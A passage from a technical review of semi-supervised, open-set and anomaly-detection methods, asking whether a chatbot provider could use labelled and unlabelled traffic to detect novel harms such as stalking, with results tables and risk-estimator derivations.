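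*SECOS* gives novel classes names instead of numbers. It needs a candidate list that contains the name of every class, including the novel ones. A language model writes a fuller description of each name, and CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, compares every unlabelled picture with every description. For each novel name, *SECOS* takes the matched pictures and trains on the half with the highest confidence. A later step processes the unlabelled pictures in batches and keeps a picture only if two ways of ranking the matches agree on exactly one name.

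On CIFAR-100, with 50 known and 50 novel classes, SECOS correctly named 82.6% of the pictures from novel classes. The best rival reached 79.5%, even with Hungarian matching. The same network reached 14.4% when trained only on labelled pictures of the known classes, so the two steps that match pictures to names account for most of SECOS's accuracy.

If the provider put both "stalking" and "caring for a parent" on the list, a text version of SECOS could give the two groups different outputs, and someone could mark one of the names as harmful in advance. It would then detect a harm that somebody had already thought of but not labelled, as guardrails steered by written definitions also do. For a harm missing from the list, the outcome is worse than with OpenMatch. SECOS assumes that every unlabelled item belongs to exactly one listed class and has no "other" class, so an unlisted kind of stalking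 would again be classified as "programming question".

Du and colleagues' method, UCDM, needs only the names of the known classes and no labelled pictures. It makes its own training pairs with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. To make a positive example for "dog", it adds noise to an unlabelled picture and then removes the noise under the prompt "A photo of a dog". To make a negative example, it adds noise in a way that steers the picture away from "dog" and then removes the noise with no prompt, which erases the dog but keeps the colours and layout. A one-vs-all classifier for dogs learns from these pairs. Once training is under way, UCDM also adds real pictures that it can label with high confidence.

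Du and colleagues compared UCDM with OpenMatch and IOMatch, both of which had 40 labels per known class. The table shows the percentage of test pictures each method classified correctly when 60% of the training data was novel. Novel pictures count as correct if the method classifies them as "other".

| Collection | Method | Known classes | Novel classes in the unlabelled data | Novel classes first seen at test time |
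|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OpenMatch | 47.4 | 50.8 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | IOMatch | 87.5 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | UCDM | 94.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenMatch | 10.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | IOMatch | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | UCDM | 45.1 | 70.4 | 79.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | OpenMatch | 10.8 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | IOMatch | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | UCDM | 15.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |

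IOMatch scored perfectly on novel classes only because it put every picture into "other". UCDM had a milder form of the same problem on Tiny-ImageNet, where it recognised about 95% of the novel pictures but put only 15.8% of the known ones in the right class. A provider who judged the CIFAR-100 results only by recall on novel items would choose IOMatch and flag all of its traffic.

The older methods may also have performed unusually poorly in this comparison. When choosing only among 20 known CIFAR-100 classes, IOMatch was right 31.1% of the time here, but Li and colleagues got 67.28% from it on 20 such classes with fewer labels. The class splits differ, though probably not by enough to explain that gap, so UCDM's lead over well-tuned versions of these methods is likely smaller than the table suggests.

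On the provider's traffic, a text version of UCDM would label both the stalkers and the families "other". Its method of making negative examples could still be useful for known harms. A language model could rewrite a fraudulent message as an honest one with the same subject and tone, and a classifier trained on the pair would learn what makes the message fraudulent instead of what it is about. Making such a pair for stalking would require someone to have already identified stalking as a harm.

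### "Harmful" as a parent category

SemiHOC, a method by Wallin and colleagues, gives unknown items a more informative label than "other". It starts from a tree whose leaves are the known classes. It should place a bird of an unlabelled species in the right genus or family, and leave an office chair in a collection of wildlife at the root.

The provider's tree might have a "harmful" branch containing fraud, hate speech and malware, and a "harmless" branch containing homework and programming. The classifier could then output "harmful, kind unknown" for a stalker and "harmless, kind unknown" for a family. Class discovery might also separate the two groups, but its cluster numbers would not show which was harmful.

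SemiHOC learns from unlabelled items by giving them subtree pseudo-labels. It adds up the probabilities of a category and everything below it in the tree, and assigns the category if the total exceeds 0.95. For example, a conversation with probabilities of 0.40 for fraud, 0.30 for malware, 0.10 for hate speech and 0.16 for "harmful, kind unknown" has a total of 0.96, so it becomes a training example of "harmful" even though no single probability is close to 0.95. As training continues, the model tends to place unknown items too far down the tree, in a specific class that they only resemble. Wallin and colleagues found that correct assignments to a category mostly come early and wrong ones late, so SemiHOC stops making new assignments to a category after the initial burst of assignments.

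Error here is the number of steps in the tree between the predicted category and the right one, averaged so that each category counts equally. On iNaturalist19, a collection of plant and animal photographs, with 20 labels per class, training on labels alone gave an error of 0.81 steps on novel classes. Ordinary pseudo-labels raised the error to 0.88, while SemiHOC reduced it to 0.69. On a tree built from ImageNet, whose top categories are abstract ones such as "physical object" and "matter", the error was 1.73 for labels alone and 1.64 for SemiHOC. The two trees have different shapes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but unlabelled data helped less on the abstract tree and left a much larger error.

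As a category, "harmful" is probably closer to "physical object" than to a family of birds. Species in a family usually share visible features, so a new one tends to look like its relatives. Fraud, hate speech and malware belong together because of what they do to people, and each may look more like some harmless activity than like the other two. Malware looks like programming, and a fraudulent invoice looks like an invoice. Wallin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to place unknown items correctly if the tree doesn't follow visible features in the pictures.

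The analogy therefore works only if the novel harm resembles the known harms more than their harmless neighbours. Stalking may do so in part. A request for help hiding a tracker in a car has something in common with a malware author's request for help avoiding detection, and the classifier might label it harmful. It would probably label a request to export a phone's location history harmless, along with programming questions. It could easily label a daughter's request to track her father's phone without upsetting him harmful, because it looks like a request for spyware.

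How often this happens will depend on the model that turns conversations into numbers. A language model may represent people's intentions better than an image model represents "matter". Wu and colleagues saw small losses after withholding one category of illicit advertisement, which suggests that some harms resemble each other. To measure how often it happens, a provider could remove one harmful and one harmless category from its labels, leave both in the unlabelled data, and count how many items from each are classified as "harmful". Wallin and colleagues ran experiments of this form on species and objects, but they used the same novel classes in the unlabelled data and the test set, so their results don't cover a harm that first appears after training.

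A tree organised by subject would be easier to learn. Conversations with stalkers and with families might both end up under "location tracking, kind unknown". A reviewer would then know where to look but would still have to read the conversations to tell the two groups apart.

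## Estimating a new class from unlabelled data

OpenMatch and its successors separate out unknown items using rules that work well on some image datasets and badly on others. Statistical theory offers a firmer basis if the unlabelled data is a mixture of familiar and new items, and the familiar items have the same distribution as in the labelled data. Subtracting the familiar items' distribution from the mixture then leaves the distribution of the new class. A classifier can learn that class without any labelled examples of it, and with enough data it does about as well as one trained with those labels. This is the strongest reason to hope that unlabelled traffic can reveal a novel harm.

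### Comparing normal items with unlabelled ones

Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, start from a sample of normal items and an unlabelled sample in which a share π is novel. For the provider, "normal" would mean everything from a known class, including fraud. The usual approach at the time used only the normal sample and flagged the kinds of items that were rare in it. This rule is optimal only if novel items are spread evenly over all possible inputs, and it can fail badly when they resemble common normal items.

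Scott and Blanchard instead train an ordinary two-class classifier to tell the normal sample from the unlabelled sample, even though many unlabelled items are themselves normal. Let h₀(x) be how common items like x are among normal items, h₁(x) how common they are among novel items, and h_U(x) how common they are in the unlabelled sample. Since h_U = (1 − π)h₀ + πh₁,

h_U(x) ÷ h₀(x) = (1 − π) + π × h₁(x) ÷ h₀(x).

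The left side rises whenever h₁ ÷ h₀ rises, so ranking items by how over-represented they are in the unlabelled sample gives the same order as ranking them by how typical they are of novel items. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that this ranking gives the highest possible recall at any chosen false positive rate. For example, if the provider set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of the normal sample, then with unlimited data no other detector with that false positive rate would catch more novel items, whatever those items looked like.

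Suppose questions about exporting a phone's location history make up 0.10% of the normal sample and 0.15% of the unlabelled traffic. These conversations look normal individually, but they are 50% more common in the unlabelled traffic. The classifier can learn this by comparing the two samples, which a detector trained only on the normal sample cannot do.

Scott and Blanchard compared their method with a detector that used only normal items. On splice, a standard benchmark where novel and normal items overlap heavily, their method had an AUROC of 0.95 and the detector had 0.42, which is worse than guessing. On a benchmark with well-separated classes, the AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.92. Novel items made up half of the unlabelled data in both tests. In a third test, they made up a tenth, and the AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.82.

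Novel items are harder to learn when they are rare. If a fraction π of the traffic is novel, a small shortfall in telling the normal and unlabelled samples apart can lead to a shortfall in recall up to 1/π times as large, or 100 times as large if π is 1%. If nothing is novel, the two samples have the same distribution and the classifier learns only noise. The provider can check for this by comparing how often a detector flags each sample. If it flags 1% of the normal sample and 5% of the unlabelled one, at least (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.01), or about 4%, of the unlabelled sample must be novel, before allowing for sampling error.

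### Measuring errors on a class without labels

Scott and Blanchard's problem belongs to a field called positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a two-class classifier from labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. "Positive" here means only that the class has labels, so it can be the harmless one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, extended the idea to several known classes. They assume that

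p_U = θ·p_known + (1 − θ)·p_new,

where p_U is the distribution of the unlabelled traffic, p_known that of the labelled data, p_new that of everything else, and θ the share of traffic that comes from known classes. The classifier f must put each item in one of the known classes or in a single extra class, "new".

Training should minimise the average loss on real traffic, R(f). Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss when the classifier sees item x and the right label is y, and E for an average over the distribution named in the subscript. Then

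R(f) = θ·E_known[ℓ(f(x), y)] + (1 − θ)·E_new[ℓ(f(x), new)].

The labelled data gives the first term. The second seems to need labelled examples of the new class, but the mixture equation also holds for averages, including the average loss for failing to answer "new":

E_U[ℓ(f(x), new)] = θ·E_known[ℓ(f(x), new)] + (1 − θ)·E_new[ℓ(f(x), new)].

Solving this for its last term and substituting gives

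R(f) = θ·E_known[ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), new)] + E_U[ℓ(f(x), new)].

The provider can estimate everything on the right-hand side except θ directly from its two sets of data. The last term treats every unlabelled conversation as new, which is wrong for most of them. The subtraction inside the first bracket cancels that mistake for the known conversations, and the remaining ℓ(f(x), y) trains the classifier to give them their correct labels. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes leaving out the subtraction as fundamentally flawed, because doing so pushes the decision boundaries into the known classes and lowers accuracy.

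Suppose θ is 0.92, and the average loss for not answering "new" is 3.00 on the unlabelled conversations and 3.20 on the labelled ones. Known conversations account for 0.92 × 3.20 = 2.944 of the 3.00. The remaining 0.056 comes from the new 8%, so the provider can calculate their average loss, 0.056 ÷ 0.08 = 0.70, without labelling any of them.

The estimate is sensitive to small sampling errors. In the same example, if chance variation lowers the 3.00 to 2.94, the estimated average loss on new conversations is −0.05, which is impossible. A large neural network can drive the estimate far below zero by memorising its training data, so Zhang and colleagues count a negative estimate as zero when they train neural networks. Shu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, keep the negative estimate but add a penalty. They also proved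 the formula above for any loss function, whereas Zhang and colleagues had proved it for losses built from one yes-or-no classifier per class. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) derives a correction of this kind for imbalanced classes in which some unlabelled positives are hard to separate from negatives.

The estimate also depends on how the provider collects its labels, because the formula assumes that the unlabelled sample has the same mix as the traffic. If staff build the labelled set by taking conversations out of the pool, too few known items remain in the pool, and *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that this biases the estimate. For example, if half of a pool is known and staff take out half of those items, only a third of the remainder is known. A provider that labels a few thousand conversations out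 of several million can ignore the effect.

### How much of the traffic is new

The provider also needs an accurate value of θ. With the figures above, using 0.93 instead of the correct 0.92 would roughly halve the estimated loss on new conversations, from 0.70 to 0.34.

Without further assumptions, no amount of data determines θ. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*. Traffic that is 92% known and 8% new is indistinguishable from traffic that is 46% known and 54% new if 46 of those 54 percentage points are new-class traffic that looks exactly like the known classes. The usual solution is to assume irreducibility, which means that no portion of the new class looks exactly like the known classes. The true θ is then the largest value for which p_U − θ·p_known never falls below zero.

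For example, suppose 10% of known conversations contain Python code and no new ones do. If 9.2% of the traffic contains Python code, θ can't be more than 0.092 ÷ 0.10 = 0.92, because a higher value would imply more Python than the traffic contains. But if 5% of new conversations contain Python code, and no other feature separates new from known any better, the share in the traffic rises to 9.6% and the estimate to 0.96. The new class then appears to make up 4% of the traffic, half its real share of 8%.

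Zhang and colleagues estimate θ with a method that Ramaswamy and colleagues published in 2016. It represents each distribution by the average of its items' feature vectors, subtracts a trial multiple of the known average from the unlabelled average, and checks whether any genuine distribution could have produced the remainder. A binary search then finds the largest multiple that passes. The error shrinks with the square root of the size of the smaller sample, so with 10,000 labelled conversations it is very roughly 0.01. If stalking were the only new activity and accounted for 400 of the provider's 4 million conversations, its share would be 0.0001, a hundredth of the error.

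The provider's labelled set also has the wrong proportions, since fraud is far more common in it than in the traffic. The formula still works if each known class gets its own θ. But Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, found that estimating the classes one at a time lets errors accumulate, causing a gross underestimate of the new class's share. Their method, PULSE, first estimates the relative sizes of the known classes, resamples the labelled data to match, and then estimates the new class's share in a single step. In tests on images, text and medical data, it was 10–25% more accurate than methods without a clear statistical model of the new class.

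Garg and colleagues also worked out when the class sizes are identifiable. A necessary but not sufficient condition is that some kinds of input never occur in the new class, and that the known classes are distinguishable on those inputs. The sizes are identifiable if each known class has some inputs that occur in no other class, or if the new class doesn't overlap with the known ones.

Liu and colleagues object that these conditions are hard to enforce in practice and fail for common distributions such as the normal distribution, whose tails overlap everywhere. They assume instead that each class is a reweighted version of one reference class:

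p_k(x) = p₀(x) × exp(a_k + b_k·φ(x)),

where φ(x) is a list of features, such as a neural network's internal representation of the item, and a_k and b_k are numbers to be estimated for class k. Under this model the classes may overlap and their sizes are still identifiable, provided that the classes differ and the new one isn't empty. The method also gives confidence intervals for the size of each class, which Liu and colleagues believe are the first valid ones for this problem. A provider could then report, for instance, that between 6% and 10% of its traffic is new. The model does describe the new class with a single set of weights, though. Stalkers and families caring for a parent would probably need different weights, and a mixture of the two does not in general fit the formula.

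### How well the estimator works

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, EULAC, on nine small datasets, mostly of images and sensor readings. They treated a random half of the classes as new and used 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items. EULAC had the highest F1, averaged over classes, on eight of the nine datasets. It scored 86.5 on handwritten digits, against 79.8 for the best competing method, and 77.3 against 54.1 on vehicle sensor data. On the three datasets where they varied the amount of unlabelled data, EULAC's score rose with more of it, as the theory predicts. An older method that also uses unlabelled data did not improve with more.

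EULAC, using a neural network and with six of ten classes known, reached an AUROC of 85.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.9% for the best method that used only labelled data. On house numbers and handwritten digits, it did about as well as the best competing method. Its CIFAR-10 result is hard to compare with OpenMatch's 99.7% because OpenMatch only had to separate vehicles from animals, while EULAC was tested on random splits in which a new class could be similar to a known one.

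Shu and colleagues' method outperformed EULAC on all six of their smaller datasets, but the gain varied widely. Accuracy rose from 87.4% to 87.8% on handwritten digits and from 73.2% to 93.0% on a set of textures.

Zhang and colleagues found that a wrong θ clearly hurt performance, though guessing too high did much less damage than guessing too low. With neural networks, they stopped estimating θ and used whichever value gave the lowest training loss, because higher values seemed to help the networks train. In these tests, half of all classes in the small datasets and four of the ten in the image collections were new, so a provider looking for a rare harm should expect worse results.

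### When familiar activity changes too

These methods all assume that members of a known class look the same in the traffic as in the labelled data, but real usage changes. In exam season, homework questions shift from essays to revision, and a classifier trained to tell labelled data from current traffic may learn to flag revision questions because they outnumber the stalkers' questions.

Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, proved that the ordinary approach can fail when a known class also changes. They analysed a simplified problem in which one feature marks the change in a known class and another marks the new class. When the new class was rare and the change in the known class was the stronger signal, the ordinary classifier's AUROC for detecting the new class was below 0.5. Their own rule scored above 0.9 on the same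 problem.

The rule, called CoLOR, requires the classifier to flag at least a chosen share of the unlabelled data while flagging as few labelled items as possible. It tries several shares at once and keeps the largest one for which the classifier flags less than 1% of the labelled data. Flagging revision questions counts against the classifier because they occasionally appear in the labelled set, while flagging stalking does not because it never appears there. One experiment used Amazon reviews, where the unlabelled data included a new kind of product and had a different balance of positive and negative reviews. Reviews of the new kind made up about 7% of the unlabelled data on average. Across this test and two image collections, CoLOR detected new classes significantly better than existing methods.

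CoLOR assumes that the new class is separable from the known ones and that every kind of known activity in the traffic has some chance of appearing in the labelled data. It would still flag the families along with the stalkers. Chaudhari and colleagues also show that one of Garg and colleagues' conditions, that each known class has inputs of its own, is no longer enough once the known classes can change, because no algorithm can then guarantee better than chance under that condition alone.

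### What the new class contains

Suppose that 10,000 of the provider's conversations consist of 9,000 with known benign activity, 200 with known harm, 700 with novel benign activity and 100 with novel harm. The two known groups make up 92% of the traffic, so θ is 0.92. A perfect estimator would isolate exactly the 800 novel conversations, of which only 100, or one in eight, are harmful.

With more unlabelled data, a real estimator gets closer to isolating exactly those 800 conversations, but its precision within the new class still cannot exceed one in eight.

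Without the 700 novel benign conversations, every conversation that the estimator isolated would be harmful, and the provider would have an excellent detector for a harm that nobody had labelled or described. The mathematics is the same in both cases, because p_new is the distribution of whatever the known classes do not account for.

### Two worlds with the same data

A better algorithm could split the 800 conversations into groups, but it could not identify the harmful groups from the same data. A short argument proves this.

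Suppose two new sets of accounts each send thousands of systematically varied questions, one set about chemistry and the other about law. In world A, the chemistry accounts belong to a rival laboratory distilling the provider's model without permission, and the law accounts belong to academics evaluating the model. In world B, the academics ask about chemistry and the rival laboratory asks about law. The conversations are word for word the same in both worlds.

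The labelled data is also the same in both worlds, because it covers only known classes. An algorithm that learns from the labelled and unlabelled data therefore produces the same classifier in both. Let a be the share of the chemistry conversations that this classifier flags, and b the share of the law conversations. In world A, its recall on novel harm is a and its false positive rate on novel benign activity is b. In world B, the two figures swap. Recall minus the false positive rate is a − b in world A and b − a in world B, and these can't both be above zero. For example, a classifier that flags 90% of the chemistry conversations and 10% of the law conversations has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate in world A, but 10% recall and a 90% false positive rate in world B. If the algorithm makes random choices, the argument holds for the averages of a and b.

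The argument holds for any amount of data or computing power, so more of either doesn't help. It applies to the estimators above, OpenMatch and methods that sort unknown items into clusters.

Anyone who reads the conversations of the stalkers and the families can tell which group is dangerous, so the two worlds rarely look this evenly matched to a person. But that reader is using knowledge of what stalking does to people, which is in neither dataset. A language model trained on much of the internet has some of this knowledge, so the argument applies only partly to a classifier built on such a model. The difference still can't be learned from the provider's labelled and unlabelled traffic alone.

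To resolve the ambiguity fully, the provider needs an assumption or information that rules out one of the worlds. It could assume that novel harms resemble known harms more than they resemble known benign activity, the same doubtful assumption behind the tree with a "harmful" branch. It could also use the sizes of the groups. In the 10,000 conversations above, a provider that knew novel harm made up 1% of traffic and novel benign activity 7% could tell which group was which, but it is hard to see how anyone would know the frequency of a harm they haven't discovered. If the groups were cleanly separated, a trustworthy label for one conversation in each would be enough, and human reviewers or a written definition of the harm might supply those labels.

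The remaining escape is to assume that there is no novel benign activity. Both worlds contain some, so this assumption excludes them both.

### If benign traffic stayed the same

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) addresses positive-unlabelled learning when the positive class changes, as with spam or malware. Its method works even if the labelled positives are completely unlike the positives that the classifier will face later, provided that the distribution of the negative class stays fixed. It otherwise needs only unlabelled data from both periods and the share of positives in each.

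For the provider, the positives would be harms. It would have labelled examples of fraud, unlabelled traffic from March and unlabelled traffic from June. One version of the method works in two steps:

1. It uses the labelled fraud and the March traffic to estimate how likely each March conversation is to be benign. Weighting the conversations by these probabilities turns the March traffic into a substitute for a labelled benign sample.
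2. It compares that sample with the June traffic. Since benign activity hasn't changed, it can treat anything in June that the benign sample doesn't account for as harmful, even if it looks nothing like fraud.

The first step is easier when positives are rare in the earlier traffic, which helps a provider whose users are mostly harmless.

In one test on newsgroup posts, the negative class consisted of posts about hobbies and things for sale. The labelled positives were posts about computing and atheism, while the positives at test time were posts about politics and religion. The two-step method misclassified 5.6% of the posts, compared with 35.3% for ordinary positive-unlabelled learning and 2.1% for a classifier trained with labels for the test period. With deer and horses as the negative class, cats and dogs as the labelled positives, and aeroplanes and cars as the positives at test time,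 the error rates were 11.2%, 47.5% and 7.7%, in the same order. So a method can detect a new kind of positive almost as well as one with labels if the negative class doesn't change.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also ran a test in which both classes changed. They trained on emails from a 2005 collection and tested on a 2007 one. The legitimate mail came largely from the energy company Enron in 2005 and from a university server in 2007. On test emails that were half spam, their methods had error rates between 25% and 33%, compared with around 41% for ordinary positive-unlabelled learning. Hammoudeh and Lowd take this as a sign that their methods are robust when the negative class shifts somewhat. But a classifier with labels for the 2007 emails had an error rate of only 0.6%, about a fortieth of their best result. They also state that when both classes can change freely, learning is impossible without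 further data or assumptions, which agrees with the two-worlds argument.

The method depends on the amount of change in benign and harmful traffic, and benign traffic is usually far larger. Novel benign activity can therefore outnumber novel harm even if benign activity changes much more slowly than attacks do, as Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest it does in areas such as spam and malware. Suppose that between March and June, novel benign activity grows to 0.5% of the traffic and novel harm to 0.01%. The benign traffic as a whole has barely changed, yet 98% of the conversations that the comparison singles out will be harmless.

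A general-purpose chatbot is probably far from meeting the condition, since its users find new harmless uses for it after product launches, news events and changes of season. A bank's customer-service assistant comes closer, because its customers ask much the same questions about cards and payments from month to month. Shortening the time between the two samples helps a little, but it also gives a new harm less time to become common enough to detect.

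The provider could also collect its benign sample at the same time as the unlabelled traffic, such as from long-standing accounts that it has good reason to trust. If families caring for a parent are as common among those accounts as elsewhere, they no longer stand out, while the stalkers still do. Scott and Blanchard's ranking argument still holds with a few stalkers among the trusted accounts, as long as they are rarer there than in the rest of the traffic. However, trusted customers have to use the service in the same ways as every other harmless user, because a group of newcomers with an unfamiliar but innocent purpose would look just like a novel harm.

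## Radio spectrum misuse: training on one anomaly and testing on others

A provider usually has labels for some harms and wants them to help detect harms it hasn't found yet. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested whether labels help with this on data that included recordings of cellular radio signals. They trained detectors on one kind of misuse and measured recall on every other kind separately. Labels for one narrow-band attack made a similar attack easy to detect. Training with these labels also cut recall on wide-band attacks to half or less, although the detector had caught nearly all of those attacks without any labels.

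### Measuring distance from normal

Anomaly detection learns what normal data looks like and flags items that differ from it. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced a method called Deep SVDD that needs only normal examples. A neural network φ turns each item x into a point, and training minimises the average of

‖φ(x) − c‖²,

the squared distance between that point and a fixed centre c. The network can pull all the normal items towards c only by picking out what they have in common, so an item without those features tends to land further away. Its distance from c is its anomaly score. Training would be useless if the network learned to send every input to c, so Ruff and colleagues fix the centre in advance and restrict the network's design to make this harder.

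*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) introduces Deep SAD, which adds a few labelled examples. It assumes that most unlabelled items are normal and pulls all of them towards the centre as before. For each labelled anomaly, it adds 1 ÷ ‖φ(x) − c‖² to the loss. This term is 4 at a squared distance of 0.25 but only 0.25 at a squared distance of 4, so training pushes labelled anomalies outwards. They don't have to end up near one another, because anomalies need not have anything in common.

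If the provider trained Deep SAD on its traffic with fraud as the labelled anomaly, the method would pull the unlabelled stalking conversations towards the centre along with the homework questions. Ruff and colleagues found that every method they tested got worse as they mixed more anomalies into the unlabelled data, though Deep SAD was the most robust.

Papers in this field use "semi-supervised" inconsistently. Ruff and colleagues call Deep SVDD unsupervised and Deep SAD semi-supervised. Ye and colleagues call Deep SVDD semi-supervised, because its training data is all normal, and Deep SAD supervised, though in one passage they follow Ruff and colleagues' usage. A claim that "semi-supervised" detectors catch new anomalies may therefore be about detectors that have never seen a labelled anomaly.

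Ruff and colleagues concluded that anomaly detectors should always use any available labels. In their main experiment, one class of pictures was normal, one of the other nine supplied labelled anomalies, and the remaining eight appeared only at test time. Deep SAD did well, but its score averaged all nine anomaly classes, including the labelled one, and such an average can rise even if the detector stops recognising some classes.

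### Narrow-band and wide-band attacks

The cellular data consists of spectrograms, which record signal strength at 128 frequencies over 125 time steps. It contains 60,000 recordings of normal use and 10,000 of each of four kinds of misuse. Two kinds are narrow-band attacks with different signals, and the other two are wide-band attacks, one with an obstacle in the signal's path.

Ye and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on 20,000 normal recordings, and Deep SAD on normal recordings plus 2,000 recordings of one kind of misuse. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of normal recordings, so that a detector could not raise its recall just by flagging more recordings of every kind. The table shows recall in percent.

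| Kind of misuse | No labels | Narrow-band (10 ms) labelled | Wide-band (unblocked) labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-band, 10 ms | 3 | 99 | 6 |
| Narrow-band, 5 ms | 2 | 93 | 3 |
| Wide-band, blocked | 99 | 38 | 100 |
| Wide-band, unblocked | 99 | 50 | 100 |

With the narrow-band labels, average recall over the four kinds rises from 51% to 70%. An operator who tracked only that average would consider the labels a success and might not notice that half or more of the wide-band attacks were now going undetected.

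The wide-band labels did no harm but helped very little. Deep SVDD already caught almost all wide-band misuse without them, and narrow-band misuse remained almost undetectable.

Other models trained with labelled anomalies gave similar results to Deep SAD. Ye and colleagues compared six models, two trained on normal data alone and four that also used labelled anomalies. Some were autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild normal items and flag those they rebuild badly. The two normal-only models caught between 89% and 99% of wide-band misuse, while the other four, after training with narrow-band labels, caught between 38% and 54%.

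### Shirts, sneakers and boots

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Tops were the normal class, and the labelled anomalies were either 600 shirts, which look much like tops, or 600 sneakers. Another test used an equal mix of both. The table again gives recall in percent at a 5% false positive rate, with Deep SVDD in the first column of figures and Deep SAD in the others.

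| Class | No labels | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Both labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9 | 71 | 11 | 69 |
| Pullover | 13 | 90 | 13 | 90 |
| Coat | 14 | 92 | 13 | 91 |
| Dress | 17 | 24 | 16 | 23 |
| Bag | 49 | 38 | 80 | 63 |
| Trouser | 32 | 7 | 31 | 5 |
| Boot | 92 | 29 | 100 | 95 |
| Sandal | 30 | 26 | 99 | 92 |
| Sneaker | 55 | 12 | 100 | 100 |

Boots look nothing like tops, and the detector caught 92% of them without labels but only 29% after training on labelled shirts. Recall fell for five of the eight unlabelled classes, yet average recall over those eight rose slightly, from 38% to 40%, because recall for pullovers and coats improved so much. An average that leaves out the labelled class can therefore still hide losses on individual classes.

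Labelling sneakers improved detection of other footwear and bags and left detection of the remaining classes almost unchanged. Labelling both shirts and sneakers kept most of the gains from labelling each alone, but recall on trousers, which resemble neither, fell from 32% to 5%. It stayed at 10% or below when Ye and colleagues changed the mix to 90% of one class and 10% of the other.

Which class loses recall also depends on the model. The autoencoders trained on shirts still detected 90% of boots, but their recall on trousers fell from 59% to 7% in one version and to 16% in the other.

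### Why labels close to normal do more damage

Ye and colleagues suggest that labelled anomalies similar to normal data force a large change in the scoring function. A sneaker is already far from the tops, so training the network to push it further away changes the function little. To separate shirts from tops, the network has to give much more weight to small differences between them. It had placed boots far from tops as a by-product of learning what tops have in common, and with no boots in the training data, nothing in the loss preserves that distance.

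*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a related explanation of why classifiers trained to separate normal items from known anomalies can miss new kinds of anomaly. Such a classifier compares how common an item is in each group. Suppose the known anomalies are patients with high blood pressure, and a new patient's pressure is dangerously low. If one in 1,000 healthy patients has such a reading, but only one in a million patients with high blood pressure does, the classifier calls the new patient normal because the reading is 1,000 times more common in the healthy group, even though it is rare there too.

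To fix this, they add synthetic anomalies, drawn evenly from the whole range of possible inputs, to the real ones. The classifier then has examples of anomalies everywhere, including at low blood pressure, and learns to flag any region where normal items are scarce. Lau and colleagues report that this can improve detection of both known and unknown anomalies on real data. The synthetic examples would also teach the provider's classifier to flag the families caring for a parent.

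### Later tests on unseen anomalies

The largest comparisons support using labels, with exceptions. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most methods designed for partial labels beat the best method that used no labels. However, the labelled anomalies came from the same mixture as the ones the detectors had to find.

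In tests on four artificial types of anomaly, labels helped most with clustered anomalies, which resemble one another, so a few examples represent the rest. On the other three types, most of the methods that used labels did worse than the best method without them. The comparison somewhat favours the methods without labels, because the best one varied by type and an operator facing an unknown anomaly couldn't know which to choose. Still, the result fits the radio data, where labels for one narrow-band attack were informative about the other narrow-band attack but misleading about the wide-band ones.

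More varied labels can also help. In *AnoOnly*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) changed Deep SAD so that its explicit loss came only from labelled anomalies, while a standard network layer tracked what the mostly normal data looked like. On CIFAR-10, as the number of labelled anomaly classes rose from one to three to five out of nine, AnoOnly's AUROC on the unlabelled classes rose from 71.7% to 78.9% and then 79.9%. Ordinary Deep SAD's fell from 68.8% to 63.5% over the same range, so extra variety didn't help a method that gave the labels too little weight. The comparison includes no detector trained without labels, so we can't tell whether the labels made any unseen class harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies normal items less precisely, which would matter to a provider worried about false positives.

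Unlike these experiments, *SPADE* (Yoon, Sohn and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when the new anomaly is already present in the unlabelled data. It splits the unlabelled data into several parts and trains a separate detector on each part together with the labelled normal items. It leaves out the labelled anomalies at this stage so that they can't bias the detectors. An unlabelled item gets a pseudo-label, "anomalous" or "normal", only if all the detectors classify it the same way. A final classifier then learns from the real labels and these pseudo-labels.

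The table shows AUROC, in percent, on anomaly types that occurred only in the unlabelled data.

| Dataset | Labels only | Labelled normal items only | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 74.1 | 64.3 | 89.1 |
| Drug | 83.3 | 76.5 | 84.9 |
| Covertype | 69.3 | 88.0 | 89.2 |

On Covertype, the classifier trained on labelled anomalies did far worse on the new types than a detector trained only on normal items, but it did better on the other two datasets. SPADE beat both on all three datasets, though only by a small margin on Drug and Covertype. When Yoon and colleagues switched off the pseudo-labels, AUROC over all anomaly types fell by about 8 points on Thyroid and 6 on Covertype. This is good evidence that unlabelled data can help a detector find an anomaly nobody has labelled.

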